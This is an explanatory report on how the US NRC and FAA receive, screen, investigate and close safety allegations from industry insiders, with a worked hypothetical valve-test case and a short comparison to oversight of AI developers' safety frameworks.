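# How nuclear and aviation regulators act on insider safety allegations, and what AI oversight could take from them

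## Why safety regulators rely on insiders

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulate the safety of civilian nuclear power and civil aviation, respectively. Both agencies send inspectors into the companies they regulate, and both run standing programs that take safety allegations from people who work there. They need these allegations because inspectors see only a small part of the work and learn about much of the rest from the company's own records. A record of a test looks the same whether or not anyone performed the test. People who want to know whether AI developers keep their published safety commitments face a similar difficulty, and the two agencies have decades of experience with it.

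### What the agencies regulate, and how they inspect

The NRC oversees nuclear power plants, the facilities that make reactor fuel, and users of radioactive materials. It gives the companies and people who hold its licenses, called licensees, the first responsibility for safety. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, counted 95 commercial reactors under NRC oversight for 2025, 90 of them in the highest performance category.

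Since 1977 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, where they keep offices. Specialists from elsewhere in the NRC join them for 10 to 25 routine inspections a year, according to the agency's 2020 background paper *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*. The inspectors check a sample of activities, which they choose based on risk, past experience and what the regulations require. The NRC also relies on the plants themselves for some of its information, since they calculate the performance indicators it follows and submit them every three months.

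That share is likely to grow. In March 2026 the Commission adopted changes which, together with earlier savings and a proposal for security inspections, cut baseline inspection hours (the minimum at every plant) by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cut by citing 25 years of improving performance and the small number of findings from some inspections. Two resident inspectors stay at each operating plant, but the NRC will do some other inspections remotely where documents and interviews suffice. Before the vote, *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) quoted former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane, who pointed to the "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima meltdown. Whether or not the cut increases risk, it means that only plant staff will witness more of the work.

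The FAA certifies an aircraft's design, then the manufacturer's system for building to that design, then the individual aircraft. It also certifies airlines, repair stations, pilots and mechanics, and its inspectors audit them and visit factories. No government staff of realistic size could check every drawing and witness every test for a new airliner, and the law lets the FAA delegate part of this work to private persons. Employees of a manufacturer do some certification work on the FAA's behalf, which can include reviewing a test plan, watching the test, and finding that a part complies with the rules. The FAA supervises them and remains ultimately responsible.

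The case for delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and that certification would otherwise take far longer. The drawback is that an engineer who acts for the FAA still draws a salary from the company whose product is under review. If a manager pressures that engineer, the FAA may miss a problem it was relying on the engineer to catch.

### What inspectors miss

In April 2024, a worker at Boeing's South Carolina factory noticed an irregularity in a required test of the join between the wings and body of a 787 and told his manager. Boeing found that several people had been skipping the test and recording it as complete, according to an email from the head of the 787 program to employees, quoted in Fortune (2024). Boeing notified the FAA, which opened an investigation into whether employees had falsified aircraft records. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Boeing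 was reinspecting every 787 still in production and had to draw up a plan for those already flying. Boeing's engineers judged that there was no immediate danger in flight. The worker reported the problem to a manager rather than the regulator, so the case doesn't test the FAA's own program. It does show what records can hide, since an auditor reading them would have concluded that the test had been done.

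At the Quad Cities nuclear plant in Illinois, insiders instead hid the cause of an event. On March 28, 2023, wrongly positioned valves let water drain from a reactor vessel and spray two workers. A senior operator knew the cause but blamed broken hoses for 10 days, including in an April 6 entry in the plant's corrective action program, the internal system where a licensee logs problems and tracks repairs. The NRC later wrote to the operator that the false account had left its inspectors unaware of the event and its causes when they needed to respond. The agency learned of the event on April 5, opened an investigation in August, and concluded in September 2024 that the misconduct was willful. The workers' radiation exposure was within federal limits. WVIK (2025), a local public radio station, reported that one operator admitted falsifying reports and had feared retaliation from management.

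The NRC relies heavily on plants' corrective action programs. The corrective action program is the only one of four original subjects that remains in the agency's team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems. The new version of the inspection uses two inspectors instead of four and takes place once every three years, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*.

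The only figure in circulation for how much of a nuclear plant's work inspectors see is old and second-hand. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, wrote around 2012 that the agency's senior managers had once put it at 5% of activities a year. The group then estimated from the 846 lowest-level findings of 2011 that about 16,000 more had gone unfound. That estimate holds only if the unexamined work resembles the examined work, which it probably does not, since inspectors go first to the equipment that matters most. The 5% figure is plausible as an order of magnitude, and the group fairly describes the system as one in which inspectors check whether the plant's owner is doing its own checks.

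Pressure on staff is even harder to find in a sample of documents, because a manager who wants a test skipped rarely puts the request in writing. Inspectors discover it mainly by asking the people under pressure. At Palisades, a Michigan plant whose owner is trying to restart it, the NRC found in 2026 that employees in two departments hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. The departments were supply chain and quality assurance, which is responsible for catching other people's mistakes. The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026) adds that the agency identified no violations there.

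Workers can see safety problems because they are present on every shift, know how long a job takes when someone does it properly, and hear the instructions that nobody writes down. They also see problems early, and Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, argued that they are best placed to catch them at the first opportunity. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had otherwise made progress but had been slow to improve its ability to act on early signs of declining safety at a plant.

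Insiders can also be wrong. A worker sees only part of a plant, may not know that an engineer has already analyzed the problem, and may be angry with a supervisor. Lochbaum, who supported the NRC's program, noted that only about a quarter to a third of the allegations it received turned out to be valid. Allegations are very useful for deciding where to look, because a regulator can inspect only a small part of what it oversees, but someone still has to investigate them.

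### Two questions in every case

When a worker reports a danger and then loses a job, there are two disputes, one over whether the safety claim is true and one over whether the employer punished the worker for making it. The answers are independent. An engineer may be right about a defect but have lost the job for an unrelated reason, or may be mistaken about the defect and still be the victim of unlawful retaliation. The first dispute turns on evidence such as test data and inspections, and the second on personnel files and the timing of decisions. Each problem also needs its own remedy, such as repairing a valve or awarding the worker back pay.

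US law largely assigns safety allegations and retaliation complaints to different agencies. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints in both the nuclear and aviation industries.

| Industry | Is the safety claim true? | Did the employer punish the worker for making it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | NRC | OSHA, for the worker's personal remedy; the NRC may also investigate, as a possible breach of its own rules |
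| Aviation | FAA | OSHA |

The nuclear row has two agencies in its last cell because the NRC treats retaliation itself as a safety matter. It can investigate and sanction the employer, but a worker who wants their job back must go to the Labor Department. The split is cleaner in aviation, where the FAA investigates only the alleged safety violation and OSHA rules on the alleged discrimination, according to the FAA's *AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program* page.

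The airlines' trade association once asked for a rule under which the FAA would decide whether a worker's complaint related to a safety violation before OSHA went ahead with the retaliation case. The Labor Department refused in OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints Under Section 519* (2003). It agreed that the FAA has authority over air safety, but left OSHA to make the first decision on whether the worker had done something the law protects, so that a retaliation case would not have to wait for the FAA's view of the underlying safety issue.

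The questions affect each other in practice. If an employer gets away with punishing one worker, others notice, and the regulator loses what the NRC, in an older text, called "a valuable source of information for improving safety". Protecting workers from retaliation therefore also helps the regulator.

### Where the protections came from

The nuclear protection is the older of the two. Congress added it in 1978 to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which created the NRC, and amended it in 1992. It is now Section 211 of that act. The NRC set up an Office of Investigations in 1982. In January 1994 a review team reported on how well the agency protected people who brought it allegations, and made 47 recommendations. In May 1996 the NRC issued two policy statements, one on keeping allegers' identities secret and one on the freedom of nuclear workers to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.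 An early NRC progress report found that the handling of allegations had generally improved, but that staff had inadvertently released allegers' identities several times within a year.

The NRC is reorganizing again. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026), a law firm's account, describes a plan to end the separate Office of Enforcement, which has run the allegation program, and to turn the Office of Investigations into a division. The NRC expected to carry it out by midsummer 2026. Under the plan, a new chief inspector's office oversees allegations and enforcement and takes in the investigators, according to the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* page. The agency concedes that splitting up the central enforcement office will lose some efficiency, but expects licensing, inspection and enforcement to work more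 closely together.

Congress enacted whistleblower protections for aviation workers on April 5, 2000, in section 519 of a law known as AIR21 (the Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century). The provision is now section 42121 of title 49 of the US Code, and part of it follows the nuclear law as amended in 1992. At first it covered employees of airlines and of their contractors and subcontractors. Congress named aircraft manufacturers explicitly only after the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

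### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), the directive for its allegation program. An *allegation* is a statement of impropriety or inadequacy in NRC-regulated activities whose validity nobody has yet established. A single allegation may contain several concerns. The *alleger* is the person or organization that submits it. An *Allegation Review Board*, a panel of NRC staff, judges how serious the matter is and decides how to evaluate it. (The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in retaliation cases, has the same initials.) An *overriding safety issue* is one that may pose an immediate or significant threat to public health, safety or security, and it calls for an immediate response.

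The board may send the licensee a *request for information* (RFI), a letter that describes the concern without naming the alleger and asks the company to investigate and report back. A concern is *substantiated* if the evaluation finds it valid, but the NRC and the FAA count this differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. At the NRC, *wrongdoing* means a willful violation of requirements, whether deliberate or through careless disregard, so it does not include honest mistakes that break a rule.

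*Protected activity* is conduct for which an employer may not lawfully punish a worker, such as reporting a violation to the employer or the government. The NRC uses the term *chilling effect* when an event leads people to think that management discourages raising safety concerns, and *chilled work environment* when the effect reaches several people, a group or a shift, as in the two departments at Palisades. An *inspector general*, an independent office within a department or agency, oversees regulators by auditing their programs and investigating misconduct by their staff.

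### AI safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards it will apply. For example, a company might commit to measuring how well each new model can break into computer networks, and to restricting access above a certain level of skill. Outsiders can read the commitment and probe the model once it is on sale, but much of what the commitment covers happens earlier, inside the company. Employees choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model to reveal what it can do, interpret borderline results, and often use the model before the public knows it exists. The developer then writes the account that everyone else reads. If a team ran a test late, ran a weaker version of it, or left a safeguard off for internal users, that account may read the same as if the team had kept every promise.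 The people on the team would know, but an outsider with access only to the finished product would have little chance of telling the difference.

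## How the NRC takes in and evaluates an allegation

The NRC handles allegations under Management Directive 8.8, which it revised in January 2024. The directive applies to the agency's own staff and covers the process from the first phone call to the closing letter.

An invented case shows how the steps fit together. On March 2, a maintenance technician at a nuclear plant phones an NRC inspector and gives her name. She says that the plant's records list an October test of a safety valve that nobody did. A second valve can do the same job. The technician does not want her employer to know she called.

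### Getting an allegation into the system

The inspector cannot turn the technician away for lack of proof. The NRC sets no threshold for accepting a concern that fits its definition of an allegation, and its seriousness affects only how much work follows. The technician could also have written a letter, sent an email or spoken to someone else at the NRC, since any employee may receive an allegation. All new employees are therefore trained in the process, normally within 30 days of starting, and staff in the regional offices and most of the relevant headquarters offices repeat the training every two years.

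Staff also have to recognize allegations that nobody sent to the NRC. If the technician had posted about the valve on Facebook or talked to a local newspaper, an NRC employee who saw the post or article could have entered it as an allegation. The NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016), a working guide for staff, has separate instructions for collect calls, abusive callers, concerns raised at public meetings and groups of workers who come forward together.

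If a technician asks to speak off the record, the NRC inspector has to refuse, because the agency treats everything its staff hear as official and acts on it. The agency probably misses some tips from people who would only talk informally, but an inspector who has heard that a safety valve went untested can hardly ignore it.

The NRC accepts anonymous allegations. If a caller will not give contact details even after hearing how the agency protects names, the employee mentions that the NRC can see the phone number and asks whether it may call back in the rare case that it needs more information. A practical drawback of anonymity is that nobody can ask the caller what they meant. In 2024, an anonymous report of a chilled work environment at Quad Cities was too vague for the NRC to evaluate, according to the agency's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*.

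Some complaints fall outside the program. If a plant has already logged a problem in its corrective action program, the person reporting it needs to explain why the plant is handling it badly. The inspector general takes complaints about misconduct by NRC staff, and complaints about ordinary workplace hazards go to the licensee and, where appropriate, OSHA. But an allegation does not have to describe a broken rule. The NRC accepts complaints that workers at a plant are afraid to raise concerns, even though no regulation requires plants to maintain a good climate for raising them and the agency cannot issue a violation when they don't.

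### The first thirty days

The directive sets time limits for most steps but no deadline for finishing the whole evaluation. Most of these limits are expectations that staff should normally meet.

| Time from receipt | What the NRC does | Date in the valve case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | The employee who took the call sends a written account to an allegation coordinator | March 7 |
| 30 days | The Allegation Review Board meets, and the NRC sends the alleger an acknowledgment letter | April 1 |
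| 180 days, then at least every 180 days | The NRC sends a status letter if any concern is still open | August 29 |
| 6 months | The board meets again if the allegation is still open, with some exceptions | September 2 |
| About every 4 months after that | The board meets again | Early January |
| No fixed limit | The NRC makes a finding on every concern and sends a closure letter | Depends on the evaluation |

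The inspector tells a supervisor and the allegation coordinator about the call, and together they consider whether the untested valve could be an overriding safety issue. Each regional office has a coordinator, who tracks every allegation there from receipt to closure. Once the coordinator has the written account, the inspector should not keep a copy.

Until the board has met, staff generally do not check whether the allegation is true or discuss it with the plant. This prevents an inspector from asking a well-meant question that identifies the technician or warns whoever falsified the record, but the valve may go unchecked for up to a month. If there is an overriding safety issue, managers can act immediately and have the board confirm their decisions afterward.

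The board has at least three members: a senior manager who chairs it, the coordinator, and another responsible person from the office handling the allegation. For alleged wrongdoing or retaliation, an investigator and an NRC lawyer should also attend, and either one who cannot attend reviews the board's decisions later. The chair makes the final decisions. The coordinator keeps minutes, which must give the reasons for each decision, so an auditor can later check why the board did or did not treat the valve as urgent.

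In the valve case, the board would probably separate the call into three concerns: that nobody did the October test, that the valve might not work, and that someone falsified the record, which would be wrongdoing if willful. The acknowledgment letter restates the technician's concerns, which lets her correct anything the NRC has misunderstood.

### Choosing how to evaluate it

The board can ask NRC staff to inspect the plant or review its documents, ask experts elsewhere in the agency for help, send the licensee an RFI, or use the results of an investigation by the NRC's Office of Investigations or another government agency. It can also combine these methods. The board sets an expected completion time for each concern according to the risk.

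NRC engineers could check the valve by comparing the October test record with work orders and instrument readings, or by watching the plant test it again. The alleged falsification would go to the Office of Investigations. Staff would draft a notice of violation to identify the rule that someone may have broken on purpose, and the board would give the investigation a high, normal or low priority. The investigators spend up to 90 days on preliminary work before setting an expected completion date.

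The technical inspection and the investigation can interfere with each other. Inspecting the valve may warn the person who falsified the record, and an RFI almost certainly would. Technical staff should therefore normally coordinate with the investigators before inspecting anything or giving the plant any information. If the danger is immediate, the office handling the allegation has to decide whether to act and risk compromising the investigation, including a possible criminal prosecution. Because the plant in the example has a second valve, the board could reasonably let the investigators go first, but that choice would be hard to defend if both valves were in doubt.

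The board meets again whenever new information changes the seriousness of a concern or the best way to evaluate it. For example, investigators might learn from the technician in an interview that she suspects other tests. Investigators send the record of such interviews to the coordinator, and staff check it for new issues. The regular meetings after six months are mainly for unresolved technical questions. If the engineers have finished with the valve and only the investigation is open, managers can follow it in their routine meetings with the investigators instead.

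An open allegation does not automatically stop the NRC from making a licensing decision. If the plant had applied to renew its license and the allegation bore on the findings needed for renewal, staff would have to decide whether they could still make those findings, given how likely the allegation was to be true and how much it would matter. For any allegation they do not expect to resolve in time, staff prepare an assessment with a recommendation on whether to delay or restrict the approval. They should send it, when possible, at least 30 working days before the licensee expects to be ready.

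### Protecting the alleger's identity

Within the NRC, only people who need the technician's name should have it. Staff find her file by its number, and the database that tracks allegations contains no names. The 2016 manual also prohibits staff from keeping a separate list that matches allegation numbers to names.

The plant's resident inspectors could notice useful evidence, but they also talk regularly with the plant's managers. A responsible NRC manager tells them about open allegations and past trends at their plant. Visiting inspectors get a similar briefing on the areas they will inspect. Inspectors in either group learn the alleger's name only if they are assigned to evaluate that allegation and need the name to do it. Once briefed, the inspectors can watch for other doubtful valve tests during their normal work.

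NRC inspection reports describe what inspectors found without mentioning that an allegation led them to look. The NRC's practice is to neither confirm nor deny to a licensee that someone is an alleger, and staff need approval from a regional administrator or office director to tell a licensee that an inspection relates to an allegation. Very rarely, the Allegation Review Board may announce that an inspection follows from an allegation, for example so that other workers can come forward. It should talk to the alleger first, and normally does not go ahead if the alleger objects.

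The NRC promises only reasonable efforts to protect a name, and it has to explain the limits to the alleger. It may disclose the name

- to deal with an overriding safety issue,
- to comply with an order from a court or an NRC hearing body, or to inform Congress or another government agency,
- to support an enforcement hearing,
- to advance an investigation of wrongdoing,
- if the Freedom of Information Act requires it,
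- if the alleger has acted in a way that defeats the purpose of the protection.

When the NRC investigates a worker's claim of retaliation, it always gives the employer the worker's name, because it cannot investigate why a company fired someone without naming that person. In other cases, it may disclose a worker's name if the worker does not object, but it normally does so only when the evaluation or the agency's mission requires it.

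For the valve technician, the most important exception is the one for wrongdoing. Investigators can decide to disclose her name without asking the office that handles the allegation. Someone at the NRC should then make a reasonable effort to contact her and explain why. So people who report falsified records get weaker protection than people who report an honest mistake, even though falsified records are among the things a regulator most needs insiders to report.

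Withholding an alleger's name also does little to protect her if the facts reveal who she is. If only three people knew that the October test never happened, an employer who is asked about it can narrow the search to those three. The board should generally not send a request for information (RFI) that would expose the alleger unless she accepts the risk or there is an overriding safety issue. When the NRC releases documents to the public, it normally removes details that could identify her. For the same reason, its annual report leaves out site statistics for most users of radioactive materials, whose workforces are so small that an employer might guess who complained.

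A worker who still will not talk can ask to become a confidential source, which usually involves a signed agreement. The NRC does not routinely offer this status, because it considers the ordinary protection enough for most people, and it does not offer it for retaliation claims. Regional administrators, headquarters office directors and senior investigators can normally grant it. Staff may then send the source letters in plain envelopes with no government return address, and drive rental cars to meetings.

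The main advantage of the confidentiality agreement is that it raises the level at which the NRC decides whether to disclose a source's name. Even for an overriding safety issue, staff must ask for the source's consent. If the source refuses or can't be reached, the decision goes to the Commission, the presidential appointees who head the agency. A court can still order disclosure, Congress can request the name, and the NRC can give it to the Justice Department without telling the source when both agencies are pursuing the same matter. The NRC can also revoke the agreement in extreme cases, such as when the source deliberately gave it false information. If a worker refuses even a confidentiality agreement, the NRC may subpoena them, provided it knows how to reach them.

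### Closing an allegation

The NRC cannot close an allegation until it has dealt with every concern in it. For each concern, staff record what they examined and whether they found it valid, and their branch chief must agree with the basis for closing it. If the plant itself investigated part of the matter, the file must also describe how the NRC checked the plant's answer.

Suppose the records confirm that nobody did the October test, but the valve passes a retest and investigators cannot establish that anyone acted willfully. The NRC would substantiate the concern about the missed test but not the other two. If instead the technician had looked at the wrong work order and another crew had done the test a day later, the closure letter would acknowledge the facts she had right and explain that there was no safety problem or violation. The board and coordinator can also close a concern because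 they have too little information to reach a conclusion.

The NRC's letter to the technician explains its finding on each concern. If the NRC plans to take enforcement action, it normally informs the plant before it informs her. Letters about security concerns give less detail. If a security weakness might exist at several sites, the NRC repeats the concern but reveals nothing about its evaluation or conclusion.

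If the technician thinks the NRC got it wrong, she can write back. The board then meets again with senior management, and the NRC should normally answer within 30 days. This second review is not independent, because the office that evaluated her allegation also reviews her objection. She can complain to the inspector general about misconduct or mismanagement by NRC staff, but that is not an appeal over whether the valve was safe.

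### How many allegations the NRC receives and substantiates

The NRC received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024. The number had been falling since 2015 but began to rise in 2021, and in 2023 and 2024 it was about the same as in 2018.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Average, 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 268 | 261 | not given |
| Reactors: share substantiated | 26% | 18% | about 22% |
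| Radioactive materials: share substantiated | 56% | 39% | about 47% |

Besides whistleblower reports, these totals include cases in which NRC staff suspected wrongdoing and cases in which a licensee's managers officially reported possible wrongdoing by their own people. Licensees reported 48% of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024. The largest single category of concerns was discrimination, the NRC's word for retaliation against workers, but wrongdoing was larger when the NRC included falsified records and counterfeit or suspect parts, which it files separately.

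The totals also exclude complaints that the NRC passes to states. Thirty-nine states regulate many users of radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the NRC, and the agency sends them complaints about those companies. In 2024, the NRC reviewed 13 of these state programs, which had received 182 allegations in a year. The reviewers read 85 of the case files and concluded that the states had consistently responded promptly and appropriately.

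The newest report on the NRC's *Allegations Annual Reports* page, last updated in July 2025, covers 2024. For later years, the best evidence comes from site tables that the NRC updates monthly. According to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, 22 operating reactor sites had at least one allegation in each year from 2022 to 2025 and in the first half of 2026. Their combined total fell from 96 in 2024 to 79 in 2025. The decline came entirely from Quad Cities and the St. Lucie plant in Florida, which both had an unusually high number of allegations in 2024. The total at the other 20 sites rose from 64 to 73. Sites with allegations every year don't represent the whole industry, but there is no sign in these figures that workers stopped coming forward in 2025.

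The NRC received 737 allegations about operating reactor sites between January 2022 and June 2026, and 81 of them, or about 11%, are still under evaluation. Both totals are sums of entries in the NRC's tables, with the 81 coming from *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received*.

### What a low substantiation rate means

The NRC substantiated 18% of the reactor complaints from 2024. The other 82% includes some that were false, some that were too vague to check, and some in which the worker had the facts right but there was no safety problem. Retaliation claims also lower the rate. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of those it received in 2024, although most of the ones that warranted investigation were still open.

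A low rate is also to be expected from a program that accepts every concern. The NRC could raise the rate by demanding documents from anyone who calls, but it would lose reports from workers like the valve technician, who know that something is wrong but have no access to the proof. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how serious the problems behind the valid allegations are, which the rate doesn't measure because it counts a trivial paperwork error the same as a disabled safety system.

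Materials concerns turn out to be valid about twice as often as reactor concerns, but this does not mean that people who work with radioactive materials are more reliable. Many of the materials allegations in recent years were about people selling products such as gunsights and smoke detectors online without the right license. It is probably much easier to confirm that a product is for sale than that a manager at a nuclear plant falsified a record. The share of reactor concerns found valid fell from 26% to 18% in a single year, which could also come from a change in the kinds of concerns that the NRC happened to close.

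The substantiation rate also depends on whether one counts concerns or allegations. In the valve case, the NRC substantiated one of three concerns. That is a rate of 33% by concern, but 100% by allegation if one substantiated concern is enough for an allegation to count. The annual report uses both words when it gives its rates, so it is not always clear which one a rate refers to.

The most serious limitation is that the rate cannot be used to measure how often the NRC wrongly rejects a valid concern. If inspectors had checked only the October test record and found it in order, the NRC would have counted the technician's allegation as unsubstantiated. A program that investigated badly could therefore have the same rate as one that investigated well but received many mistaken complaints. To tell them apart, someone outside the program would need to re-evaluate a sample of closed cases.

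### The 2026 reorganization

At the end of 2025, the Office of Enforcement still had a central team that processed allegations for the headquarters offices, according to the NRC's *Enforcement* page. The office's director and the team's leader were both in acting roles.

The NRC announced its reorganization in February 2026. *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC intended the changes to meet two of President Trump's executive orders, Order 14300 on reforming the NRC and Order 14210 on reducing and reorganizing the federal workforce. The plan the NRC published in April splits the allegation staff between the new chief inspector's office and the office that regulates radioactive materials.

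The 2024 directive relies on the structure that this plan abolishes. Under the directive, the director of the Office of Enforcement appoints the Agency Allegation Advisor, who runs the program and reviews each region's handling of allegations every two years. The director also approves interim changes to the rules. The NRC has to give these jobs to someone else, and whoever gets them may also be responsible for the inspections that an allegation calls into question.

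The change for investigators may matter more. Under the directive, if the head of the Office of Investigations and the head of a technical office disagree about whether to investigate, the dispute goes to a deputy executive director and then, if necessary, to the agency's top staff official. Once the investigators become a division under the chief inspector, the chief inspector could settle a disagreement about a reactor case without anyone outside the office hearing of it. About 70% of the investigators' work concerns reactors. A single office could more easily coordinate the valve inspection with the falsification inquiry. But if the valve had gone untested for years while NRC inspectors accepted the records, the chief inspector would decide how hard to pursue a case that embarrassed the inspectors.

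## How the FAA handles safety complaints from industry insiders

The NRC handles allegations through one program, but the FAA has several channels. The channel a worker chooses affects whether they can stay anonymous, who investigates, and whether the complaint is counted in the figures the FAA sends to Congress.

### Where an insider can complain

Airline and factory workers, FAA employees and the public can all file reports with the FAA Hotline by phone, email, letter or web form. Staff answer on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern time. After hours, a caller with an urgent safety problem can reach an operations center in Washington, which forwards the call to an air safety investigator. The hotline made more than 5,500 referrals to FAA offices in the year ending September 2022, according to the FAA's *Annual Report to Congress* (2023).

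The hotline accepts anonymous reports but doesn't reply to them. An internal order, last revised in November 2022, also offers two forms of confidentiality (FAA, 2022). In one, only the hotline staff know the reporter's name, and they relay the investigators' questions and the reporter's answers. In the other, the investigators get the name too. Unlike an anonymous tip, the first option keeps the reporter reachable, but it depends on the hotline staff keeping the name secret. In February 2022, an FAA employee reported that someone had misused the hotline password and confidential information about complainants. The FAA investigated and made recommendations to two of its own safety offices.

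The second channel is the AIR21 complaint form, open to employees of US airlines, aircraft and component manufacturers, and their contractors and subcontractors. Complaints cannot be anonymous, but the FAA keeps the worker's name from the company, and its inspectors do not reveal that they are investigating a whistleblower's complaint, according to the FAA's *How to File an AIR21 Whistleblower Complaint*. This confidentiality is of little use to a worker who also files a retaliation complaint, because OSHA must give the employer the worker's name and allegations. AviationPros' *From The FAA*, an undated trade column, says the program's records become subject to the Freedom of Information Act once an investigation ends.

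An AIR21 complaint must relate to a violation of an FAA order, regulation or standard. The FAA counts manuals and training programs it has approved for a particular company as standards, so a mechanic can complain that an airline is ignoring its own approved manual even if no general regulation covers the point. Workers have 90 days to file a retaliation complaint with OSHA. They can still report the safety issue to the FAA after that, although the delay may make enforcement harder.

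FAA employees can use the hotline or a separate internal whistleblower program. They can also go to the Transportation Department's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that takes disclosures from government employees. Since August 2022, the FAA has had an ombudsman who advises its employees on these options. Eight employees consulted the ombudsman in the first two months, seven of them about retaliation, and the ombudsman advised five to go to the Office of Special Counsel.

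### Screening a complaint

The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation runs the hotline and both whistleblower programs. In a 2012 law, Congress required the FAA to have an independent office for safety disclosures. The Secretary of Transportation appoints its director for five years, but the director reports to the FAA administrator, according to the FAA's *The Office of Audit and Evaluation* (2014).

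Under that 2014 order, the office reads a whistleblower's disclosure and any documents that came with it, and asks whether there is a "substantial likelihood" of one of three things:

- a violation of aviation law or of an FAA regulation or order,
- an act or omission that poses a high risk to aviation safety,
- gross misconduct by FAA employees in a matter of aviation safety.

If so, the office investigates. It does not take up matters already before a court or an administrative appeal body. It also does not take up matters that another part of the FAA is investigating for enforcement, unless the complaint alleges retaliation.

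The NRC has no such threshold. The FAA screens complaints before most of the fact-finding, which saves inspectors from chasing weak ones but probably also screens out some from workers who, like the valve technician, have no proof.

In fiscal 2022, the office received 154 safety disclosures. It referred 70 for investigation, sent 35 to the hotline, and decided the other 49 needed no further investigation. The FAA says those 49 either described no violation, duplicated another complaint, or concerned something it had already investigated.

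FAA spokesman Ian Gregor said the agency also discards complaints when it does not believe that making them put the worker's job at risk. This makes sense for a program that Congress created together with a protection against retaliation, but it has no bearing on whether the aircraft is safe. The FAA could discard a report of a real defect from an inspector who kept their job. The report might still reach investigators through the hotline, but the annual figures do not show why the office sent 35 complaints there or what happened to them.

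### Who investigates, and what the complainant learns

The Office of Audit and Evaluation usually gives a complaint about a company to the part of the FAA that regulates that company. Flight Standards Service, which oversees airlines, pilots and repair stations, investigates most of them. Aircraft Certification Service handles complaints about manufacturers. In February 2022, for example, it received a complaint that a manufacturer had improperly removed quality inspections from its production process, and it found a violation. In November 2021, an employee with delegated authority complained that someone had interfered with their work for the FAA, and the FAA still listed that case as under investigation in its January 2023 report.

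These offices know the companies and the rules, but they may also have missed the problem themselves. If an airline has been breaking a rule for years, the inspectors who oversee it have some incentive to find that it hasn't. For hotline reports that accuse FAA employees of wrongdoing, the FAA says the investigators should be people who have no involvement in the matter and do not work in the office concerned. This rule does not apply to reports that accuse only the airline.

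The conflict of interest has arisen in practice. In fiscal 2022, the Office of Audit and Evaluation handled four disclosures from FAA employees who said that officials had overlooked many serious safety problems at a passenger airline. The office found violations in all four cases.

A hotline report goes through these steps:

1. A hotline analyst acknowledges the report, unless it is anonymous, and contacts the reporter if it is unclear. The analyst can close it if there is still too little information.
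2. The analyst sends it to the responsible part of the FAA, either for investigation or just for information.
3. The investigating office reviews the documents, interviews any witnesses the reporter named, and contacts the reporter where it can.
4. It writes a report that states whether each allegation was substantiated in full, in part or not at all, whether any rule was broken, and what the FAA has done about it.
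5. The hotline analyst checks that the report answers the allegations and sends it back if it does not.

Investigators normally have 45 business days (about nine weeks), but they have 90 for medical matters and 180 for parts that may lack FAA approval. They can ask for an extension in any of these cases.

The reporter gets a copy of the investigators' report, normally without the supporting documents, within five business days after the Office of Audit and Evaluation accepts it. A dissatisfied reporter can appeal in writing, with evidence. If the office accepts the appeal, it sends the case back to the original investigators, so hotline users have the same problem as NRC allegers who object to a closure letter.

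It is less clear how much complainants learn about penalties. The investigators' report should describe any enforcement action. But *Handling and Investigating Complaints* (2020), a temporary FAA notice to Flight Standards staff, cited the Privacy Act and prohibited staff from giving complainants specific information about enforcement. Under that notice, a mechanic could learn that an allegation was correct without learning what action the FAA took against the airline.

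When a complaint is about the FAA itself, the Office of Audit and Evaluation sends its findings and recommendations to the administrator, who must respond formally. The office tracks the corrections, but the part of the FAA that caused the problem is responsible for making them.

The FAA may end up investigating a complaint about itself even when the complaint is made outside the agency. In January 2024, the Office of Special Counsel referred a disclosure about FAA leadership to the Secretary of Transportation. Nineteen days later, the department delegated the investigation to the FAA, where the Office of Audit and Evaluation carried it out (FAA, December 2024). Referrals by the Office of Special Counsel can still lead to changes. AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes* describes a case about medical reviews for air traffic controllers, after which the FAA increased its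 medical officers from 52 to 78.

People disagree about whether the Office of Audit and Evaluation is independent enough. A Senate committee reported in December 2020 that the office's investigations were not necessarily independent or impartial, and the FAA administrator then asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to review it. Tom Devine, a lawyer at the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers, objects that the administrator has the final say and that the FAA's lawyers review the rulings. He advises people to avoid the program. Gregor replied that the law bars the administrator from blocking an investigation, that the program left the chief counsel's office in 2012, and that it has adopted the professional standards for federal inspectors general. Both men could be right, since an administrator who cannot block an investigation may still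 decide what to do with its results.

### Voluntary safety reporting

Pilots and mechanics also file many reports that are not complaints. NASA has run the best-known program for these, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 1976, and it has received millions of reports, according to Namowitz in *FAA steps up on confidential safety reporting*. A pilot who accidentally flies at the wrong altitude can report the mistake to NASA and, in many cases, avoid an FAA penalty. The FAA gives up some chances to punish people to learn about errors it would otherwise never hear of.

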